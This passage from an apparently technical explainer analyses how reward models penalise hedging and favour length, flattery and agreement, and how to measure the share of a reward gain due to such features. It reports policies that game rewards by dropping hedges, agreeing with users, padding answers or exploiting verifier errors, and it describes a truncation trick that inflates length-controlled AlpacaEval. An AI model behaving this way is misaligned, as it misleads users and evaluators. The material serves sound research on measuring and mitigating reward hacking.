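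The phrases that Zhou and colleagues collected gave some indication of whether an answer was right. Answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty 53%, compared with 25% for guessing. However, most of these phrases appeared only because the prompt asked the model to express its certainty. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained one.

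Those models date from 2023, but later work reports similar results. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a review of several studies, reports that models tend to prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and that they use hedging words inconsistently. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out. When working from images, the models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions and almost never gave a generic hedge. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece only 53% of the time, so it often had reason to express uncertainty.

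### How reward models score a hedge

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models discourage hedging, using the same five models as in their padding experiment. They took questions with known answers from four collections and wrote each answer in two forms. The direct form began "The answer is", and the hedged form began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

A reward model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones in the subject should rank the direct right answer highest, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer. The table shows how often each model scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong one. The last column shows how much accuracy fell when the right answer was hedged and the wrong answer was direct, compared with when both were direct.

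| Reward model | School maths | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (plausible wrong answers) | BigBench (mixed tasks) | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
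| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |

In 19 of the 20 combinations, the reward model scored the direct wrong answer higher. Hedging a right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. This appears as 22.6% in the paper's main text, but the figures for individual models are in percentage points, so an accuracy of 80% would fall to about 57%, not 62%. On the school maths questions, all five models ranked the hedged right answer below the direct wrong answer more than half the time.

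The exception is the Allen Institute model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. This may reflect calibration, since the model seems to have favoured hedges mainly where it was unreliable. It preferred the direct form of the right answer 84.6% of the time on PlausibleQA questions it could answer, but only 23.5% of the time on those it got wrong. It showed little of this pattern on the other three collections, where it preferred the direct right answer at least 82% of the time even on questions it got wrong.

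Fein and colleagues then removed the direction for hedging from each model's activations, as they had done for padding. The loss of accuracy shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The penalty for hedging therefore seems to have contributed little to the models' ability to recognise good answers. The experiment used only one hedge, at the start of a short answer to a question with a single right answer, so it doesn't show how the models would score "results may vary" at the end of a long answer.

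The penalty probably comes from the preference data. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets behind the OpenAssistant DeBERTa model and found weakeners in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When annotators compared a text containing a weakener with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often. The researchers also gave the reward model questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a judge would choose the plain one.

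As with length, a slight preference in the labels became a strong one in the reward model. The size of the effect depends on the test, because Fein and colleagues found their smallest penalty on the same DeBERTa model.

Trained policies have shifted from weakeners to strengtheners, as one would expect. In the GPT-3 family, Zhou and colleagues found that the base model and the version fine-tuned on instructions used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. LLaMA-2 made the same switch between its base and chat models, though the chat model had undergone both instruction fine-tuning and RLHF.

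A policy trained on a reward like this is more likely to exploit it by deleting hedges. A hedge flag therefore needs a lower limit, as a length flag does, and should fire when the share of hedged answers drops well below the reference policy's share. Fewer hedges may be appropriate if the policy has also become more accurate, so the developer should check how often it hedges its wrong answers. A policy that used to hedge half of its wrong answers and now hedges a tenth of them has become more misleading, even if the total number of wrong answers hasn't changed.

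### Flattery, warmth and sycophancy

Flattery is praise that the user hasn't earned or doesn't need. Warmth responds to the user's situation. Sycophancy is agreement with a false or contested view because the user holds it. A phrase list may not distinguish flattery from warmth, and it can miss sycophancy completely.

Suppose someone smells gas, turns off the supply, goes outside and asks what to do next. A good reply might begin, "It was smart of you to turn the gas off before you left." This matches the same pattern as "It's smart of you to think about this before storing your food" in the inflated rice answer, but it reassures the user that they took the right step and needn't go back in, while the rice compliment adds no information. A rule could require the compliment to mention something the user did, but "think about this" would also pass, so someone has to read the sentence.

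A compliment list can miss sycophancy and flag a correct answer instead. Suppose a user says they always leave cooked rice on the counter overnight to cool before freezing it, and asks whether that is right. One answer reads, "Yes. Once it has cooled overnight, freeze it in a sealed bag." Another reads, "Great question! No, freeze it within an hour, because bacteria can multiply in warm rice." The list flags the second answer, which is correct, and passes the first, which could make the user ill.

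Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy in reward models by adding a suggested answer, rather than a compliment, to the user's message and recording how often the reward model then preferred that answer. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with a wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
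|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The Allen Institute model almost always agreed with users who were right, but it abandoned a correct answer in 58% of cases when the user suggested a wrong one. Removing a single direction from the activations could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A reward model's bias against hedges is apparently a simpler fault than its bias toward agreeing with users, which overlaps with the useful behavior of taking their information into account.

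*BiasReducer*, a more successful correction, edits a reward model's final layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a score. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that both best-of-$n$ selection and GRPO training produced less sycophantic answers of about the same quality with an edited 7-billion-parameter reward model than with the original. The original presumably rewarded some of that sycophancy.

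Developers can also penalise sycophancy directly if they can detect it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes simulated medical conversations in which the reward partly favours sycophantic replies by design. The researchers compared ways to stop a 4-billion-parameter model from exploiting this, including penalties for replies flagged by a monitor. The best methods kept performance close to that of a model trained without the loophole and did not significantly increase reward hacking. But imperfect monitoring was one of the main difficulties, and a monitor that relied on a list of compliments would miss replies that agree with the user without complimenting them.

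### Kimi K2's rules against praise

Some developers put rules about phrases into the reward itself. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a critic model that judged open-ended answers against written criteria during reinforcement learning. The criteria included two prohibitions. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!" or "That's a beautiful question". It also must not explain why it is good or how well it has met the request, though it may describe its own content.

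String matching could enforce most of the rule on opening praise, but the rule on self-praise depends more on meaning. "This poem has three short verses" describes the content, while "This poem captures exactly the mood you wanted" praises it, even though the sentences have similar grammar. A critic can judge the difference, but this requires running another model.

Broader criteria require a tone that fits the conversation, empathetic where appropriate, and an answer free of "unwarranted flattery", so the critic can reward warmth and penalise flattery. The ban on opening compliments makes no exception for appropriate warmth, so the reply to the person who smelled gas would break it. That reply would pass if its first sentence were moved to second place, and a policy could learn to move "Great question!" in the same way.

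According to the report, the prohibitions also cover disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", although the two rules don't mention them. Another criterion favours a single clear answer when the user has to choose between options. Together, the prohibitions and this criterion can reward confident answers to questions that have no certain answer, and the report acknowledges that Kimi K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result. The report suggests that later versions could treat calibrated uncertainty separately.

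This makes explicit the penalty that Fein and colleagues found in ordinary reward models. The rules target stock hedges, which the report says the critic often penalises as "non-informative or performative". But they also discourage useful hedges. A narrower rule could ban disclaimers that would fit any answer, such as "results may vary", and allow hedges that name what is uncertain, such as "I'm not sure whether your freezer gets cold enough".

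### Whether hedges help readers

Whether losing hedges matters depends on how people use them. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of the groups, half of these answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

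| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by almost nine points, though people without an AI system still did at least as well. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

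Random hedges must have improved accuracy by making people more likely to reject wrong answers in particular. Half of the system's answers were wrong, so if agreement had fallen equally for right and wrong answers, accuracy would not have changed. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation. In the group with first-person hedges, participants searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, but they were about equally accurate on both (75.7% and 73.6%). The hedges may have made them warier of the system as a whole. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same wariness would help much less and could waste people's time.

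In a test where checking was harder, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task and asked whether they would accept the model's move. Most participants could not see the board, so they had to judge from the model's message. Only 36% of the moves were correct.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
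| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on wrong moves, participants judged about as well as those who could see the board. The same wording helped much less when its placement was based on the model's own uncertainty. Of those hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so the placement was little better than chance. Participants accepted hedged correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves without a hedge.

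Randomly placed hedges helped in the medical experiment, but poorly placed ones did not clearly help in the puzzle, plausibly because the medical participants could follow links or search the web after seeing a hedge. The puzzle participants had only the message, so an uninformative hedge gave them a reason for doubt and no way to resolve it. The precise description added about five words and, without any hedge, reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, probably because people could compare it with their request.

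Showing an AI's uncertainty in more detail doesn't always make people check its answers more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied the level of detail. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty display instead.

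Zhou and colleagues had participants repeatedly choose whether to rely on an AI agent's answer to a trivia question or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers beginning "I'm certain it's", so deleting a hedge has about the same effect as adding a claim of confidence. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time over 50 rounds.

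In two other versions, the agent misused its phrases five times in the first 20 rounds and was then calibrated for the remaining 30. When it had hedged right answers, participants' accuracy recovered from 66% in the early rounds to 98% in the later ones. When it had been confident about wrong answers, accuracy rose only from 76% to 86%, and participants also began to rely more on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Each version had only 25 participants, but the difference suggests that a policy with too few hedges could do more lasting harm than one with too many.

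## How much of the reward gain these features explain

When a length flag fires during training, the reward has usually risen too, and a developer will want to know how much of that rise came with the extra length. Singhal and colleagues proposed comparing the rewards of similar-length answers from before and after training. They call the remaining increase the non-length reward gain. Developers can do similar accounting for lists, bold text and stock phrases, but each feature's share of the gain is harder to interpret when several features rise together.

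### Non-length reward gain

The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the reference policy and the trained policy, and score them all with the reward model.
2. Sort the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide.
3. In each bucket, subtract the reference policy's average score from the trained policy's.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers it holds from both policies.
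5. Divide the result by the total reward gain.

If bucket $b$ holds $n_b$ answers and its average score changes by $\Delta R_b$, while the average over all answers changes by $\Delta R$, then

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\Delta R_b}{\sum_b n_b}, \qquad \text{non-length share} = \frac{\mathrm{NRG}}{\Delta R}.$$

Here is an invented example with 100 answers from each policy and, for simplicity, only two buckets.

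| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 answers, reward 0 | 20 answers, reward 1.0 | 0.20 |
| After training | 20 answers, reward 0.1 | 80 answers, reward 1.1 | 0.90 |

The total gain is 0.70. Scores rose by 0.1 in each bucket, so the non-length reward gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6, about 86%, came from the shift toward long answers, which scored one point higher than short ones both before and after training.

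When researchers say that length "explains" 86% of a gain, they are dividing the gain arithmetically. In this example, the reward would have risen by only 0.1 if the scores in each length bucket had changed as they did but the mix of lengths had stayed the same. This doesn't prove that the reward model scores length itself or that the longer answers are worse.

Counterfactual pairs can give better evidence of what caused the gain. Suppose the developer adds 100 words of filler to some answers and their scores rise by 0.05 on average. If training lengthened the answers by 150 words and the effect grows in proportion to length, filler of that kind would account for about 0.075 of the 0.70 gain, or 11%. Most of the 86% would then have come from something else that long answers tend to have.

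One weakness of the bucket calculation is that its result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose the short answers had gained 0.4 and the long ones had lost 0.2, for a total gain of 0.52. The non-length share would be 54% with the old mix of lengths as weights, −15% with the new mix, and 19% with the combined counts that Singhal and colleagues used. When results differ this much between buckets, it is better to report each bucket separately.

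Another weakness is that each bucket mixes answers to different prompts. After training, the short bucket might contain only answers to questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" If the reward model scores answers to such questions highly, the bucket's average will rise even if no answer has improved. Subtracting each prompt's average score before sorting the answers removes most of this problem.

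### Llama-7B on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues applied the method to Llama-7B in 2023. They trained the model with PPO against reward models for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, then generated answers to 500 held-out prompts from each dataset.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
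| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

Length therefore accounted for 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. These percentages are approximate and seem to depend on the sample of answers, since average rewards elsewhere in the same paper imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10 instead.

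The WebGPT figure is also based on few length buckets. Measuring the change in reward within a bucket requires answers from both policies, and few buckets had both because the answers more than doubled in length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with three times the KL penalty, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. Length still accounted for 85% of the gain, though the gain was only 0.20.

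The high share of the reward gain on Stack that length doesn't explain may partly reflect the 256-token limit on answers. The starting model's answers already averaged 203 tokens, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. Stack's questions are also technical, so the reward model may have been able to learn from more than length.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because Singhal and colleagues used one small model, updated only a small set of added weights, and trained the reward models on datasets that few developers would choose today. With one of the newer reward models that penalize padding, a policy that pads its answers would lose reward, so the non-length share could exceed 100%.

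Even in 2023, the pattern depended on what the reward model was for. Singhal and colleagues also trained one for harmlessness, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Training against it did not make the answers longer, probably because a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. But the outputs eventually began to look strange, which suggests this reward model had other shallow features to exploit.

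### Training on length alone

To find out how much the learned reward contributed beyond length, Singhal and colleagues replaced it with a target length $L$:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

WebGPT's target is 156 tokens, so an answer of that length scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, regardless of content. As a simpler comparison, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's, with the average length in brackets.

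| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. By this measure, three learned reward models were no better than a formula that ignored the content of the answers.

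The judge was a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues warned that it might favour long answers. On Stack, picking the longest of eight answers won 57% of the time, almost as often as either kind of training, so a bias towards length in the judge could have produced all the Stack results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest answer did no better than chance. The policies trained on length did better there with shorter answers, so training must have changed something besides length.

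Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive text would have moved the policy far from the reference policy, so writing more descriptive answers may have been the easiest way to reach the target length. The RLCD results fit this explanation, since removing the penalty lowered the win rate from 64% to 51% even though the answers grew by two-thirds. On Stack, removing it made almost no difference. The experiment therefore shows that a length target can reproduce the measured benefit of these learned rewards, but not that the judge preferred the answers for their length.

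### Length penalties and balanced data

If a policy can raise its reward in other ways, it should still be able to do so when extra length is costly. Singhal and colleagues tested this by changing the reward to

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{\ell(y)}{N}\right)\sigma,$$

where $N$ is roughly the starting model's average length and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards. An answer twice as long as $N$ loses one standard deviation. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward failed to rise during training. On RLCD it did rise, but the policy lost to the one trained without the penalty.

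The researchers also tried several other changes. For each one, the table shows the average answer length and the win rate against ordinary PPO. A win rate below 50% means the change made the answers worse.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Length penalty | training failed | training failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
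| Replacing overlong answers during training | 127 tokens, 48% | training failed | training failed |
| Rescaling the rewards | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Balancing the preference data by length | none reported | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |

The failures suggest that these reward models offered little to learn apart from length, but the penalty may also have been too crude. Other results in the table show that much of the extra length was unnecessary. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 with no measurable loss in quality as rated by the judge.

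Balancing the Stack data, as Bu and colleagues later did with WebGPT, worked best. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained with it beat ordinary PPO while giving shorter answers than the starting model. On RLCD, the same procedure reduced the correlation between score and length only from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing doesn't work reliably.

More recent work has found larger gains without extra length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO roughly doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average length rose only to 1,178 tokens. The answers grew and then shrank during that training. Because the average length hardly changed overall,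 length can't explain much of the 15.6-point gain, although formatting or tone still could.

### Regression on several features

Buckets work poorly for several features at once, because ten levels each of length, list items, bold spans and hedges would make 10,000 buckets, most of them empty. The usual alternative is a regression, which estimates how the reward changes with each feature while the others stay fixed.

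Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, call the resulting coefficients "feature imprints". They used 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

$$r(x_i, y) = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_i, y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\phi_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\alpha_i$ is a separate baseline for each prompt, which deals with the problem of comparing scores across prompts.

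They did this for an OpenAssistant reward model before and after it was trained on these pairs. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so the later version scored a harmless text about two points higher than a harmful one with the same other features. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later version was apparently more sensitive to what its developers wanted and less sensitive to style, though it still scored eloquent text higher.

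The method works equally well with word counts and list items. To turn a coefficient into a share of the reward gain, multiply it by the change in the feature's average and divide by the total gain:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\beta_k\,\big(\bar\phi_k^{\text{after}} - \bar\phi_k^{\text{before}}\big)}{\Delta R}.$$

If training raised the share of eloquent answers from 40% to 70%, the increase would account for 0.24 points of reward at a coefficient of 0.81. Revel and colleagues warn that some of their labels may change with a different labelling model. A rule that counts list items avoids this problem because it always gives the same count for the same text.

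### Why the shares do not add up

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for every extra 100 words and 0.1 for every list item. Training makes the average answer 100 words longer and adds five list items, so the reward rises by 1.0, half from each feature. In the answers used for the regression, every extra 100 words comes with an average of four more list items, and every extra list item comes with an average of 20 more words.

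A regression on length alone gives a coefficient of 0.9 per 100 words, which includes the reward for the four list items that come with those words. Similarly, a regression on lists alone gives 0.2 per item, which includes the reward for the 20 words that come with each item.

| Features in the regression | Share for length | Share for lists |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 90% | |
| Lists only | | 100% |
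| Both | 50% | 50% |

Measured separately, the shares of the reward gain explained by length and by lists add up to 190%. Adding the features one at a time doesn't settle how much each explains, because the result depends on the order. If length is added first, it explains 90% and lists add 10%. If lists are added first, they explain the whole gain and length adds nothing.

Only the regression with both features recovers the true split, and its estimates become less reliable as the features become more correlated. Revel and colleagues checked for this with the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ measures how well the other features predict a given feature, and removed any feature with a factor above 5. Length and lists in this example have a factor of exactly 5, so both would be kept. Removing a feature doesn't remove its effect on the reward, which then shows up in the coefficients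 of the remaining features.

A developer who has to report one figure can report the share of the reward gain that all the counted features explain together, which doesn't depend on how credit is divided among them. A range for each feature, from its share with the others included to its share alone, shows how much its credit depends on that division.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

Real votes show the same overlap. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a strength $\beta$. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's researchers added style to the formula:

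$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big).$$

The vector $z$ contains the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and $\gamma$ contains the weights that the regression fits. Each difference is relative to the total, before a final normalization:

$$z_k \propto \frac{\phi_k(A) - \phi_k(B)}{\phi_k(A) + \phi_k(B)}.$$

A 20-token gap therefore counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The ranking uses only the strengths $\beta$, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

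| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Adding length to the regression reduced the coefficient for lists by 72%, but adding markdown reduced the coefficient for length by only 7%. Answers with lists tended to be longer, and that length accounted for most of their apparent advantage. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, the length coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models.

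The effects of length and markdown on rank are not additive. Grok-2 mini fell nine places, from 6th to 15th, when the regression included only length, and also when it included only markdown. When the regression included both, the model fell to 18th, a drop of 12 places rather than 18. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th with both, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMArena later added emoji and tone to its regression, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each conversation. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.042 when the regression left out length and markdown and 0.029 when it included them, so some of the apparent effect of a very positive tone came from length and markdown.

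The site, now called Arena, has continued to extend the regression. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats it had converted into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a feature for each bias. Arena still publishes style-controlled data for its text leaderboard. *Text style control is out of sync*, by andreferretti, pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the dataset, and a maintainer added it.

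Arena's coefficients describe what voters choose, so they can't be used to calculate shares of a reward gain. To apply the method to a reward model, a developer would replace each vote with the answer the model scores higher, or regress the score gap directly. The second option is better here because it keeps the size of the gap. LMSYS also cautioned that its results are observational and could be confounded, since answers that explain their reasoning may be both longer and better. It said it wanted to run randomized trials.

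### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know what a model's AlpacaEval win rate would be if its answers had the same length as those of the baseline model it competes with. They modelled the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

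The first two terms are the models' overall strengths. The next is the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function makes very large differences count for little more than moderate ones. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

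Asking for longer answers raises the adjusted win rate much less than the ordinary one. Dubois and colleagues compared one GPT-4 model's answers under different prompts with its own normal answers. Its ordinary win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The adjusted win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement was fairly weak ($p = 0.07$).

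The adjustment also changed the ranking in a way that fits reward hacking. A Mistral model that was trained on a reward model's preferences and used best-of-16 selection fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that lost the most places were generally open models trained with RLHF. Their developers may have been optimizing for AlpacaEval, but other differences between open and proprietary models could have contributed.

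Controlling for length creates a new way to cheat, which is to cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave its good ones alone. The losses would then coincide with short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, which won 3.7% of ordinary comparisons after the cuts. Adjusting for length raised the win rate to 25.9%, or to 12.2% with a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small.

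A simpler adjustment, which averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, did worse. The same trick raised this average by 40.8 points, because one of the two groups could consist of only a few good answers. Non-length reward gain can have a similar error when a bucket holds only a few answers, so developers should set a minimum number of answers per bucket and report how many answers they left out.

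### Coefficients depend on the answers

A regression describes how the reward model scores one set of answers, and training produces a different set. Lamparth and colleagues therefore treat a coefficient as dependent on the reward model, the chosen features and the answers. The coefficient for length can differ after training even if the reward model hasn't changed.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for every 100 words up to 200 words and nothing after that. The reference policy's answers have 100 to 200 words, with an average of 150, and the trained policy's have 300 to 400, with an average of 350. A regression on the first set gives a slope of 0.5 per 100 words, so the estimated gain from length would be 1.0. A regression on the second set gives a slope of zero, so the estimate would be zero. The actual gain from length is 0.25, because the reference answers are on average 50 words short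 of 200. Buckets would not help, because the two sets have no lengths in common.

To check for this problem, developers can run the regression separately on answers from the reference policy, the trained policy and a checkpoint from the middle of training. If the coefficients differ a lot, they can calculate the contribution between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and add up the results. Answers from neighbouring checkpoints usually overlap enough in length for the bucket method to work too.

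The list of features can also become incomplete when penalizing one feature produces another. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made their policy overconfident, and also less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. A regression that included length but not confidence would have missed the overconfidence. They also surveyed 30 papers on reducing reward-model biases and found that none gave enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

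### Rubric rewards

Many developers now use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes it easier to work out where a reward gain came from, because each part of the reward is tied to a specific criterion.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated reward gains due to the verifier's mistakes from those due to the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

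The researchers measured the verifier's mistakes by taking the criteria it had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculating the weighted share that all three stronger models rejected.

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, about two-thirds of the newly credited criteria were mistakes by this measure. A typical mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only one of two requirements. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to it.

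*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects. If the criteria have equal weights, the gap between the two judges' scores equals this share minus the share that only the stronger judge accepts. This share measures how much of the current reward is undeserved, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the latest improvement is undeserved.

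A better verifier can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria into types and measured how often the policy's answers met the criteria of each type before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. The last column of the table shows each change multiplied by the type's share of the total weight.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Contribution to the gain, in points |
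|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Correctness of the answer | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

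The first five types reward an answer for containing something, and they account for nearly all of the 13.5-point gain. Safety disclaimers have 8.4% of the weight but account for about a fifth of the gain. A policy can meet many of the disclaimer criteria by telling the user to consult a doctor, and a phrase list would detect that advice.

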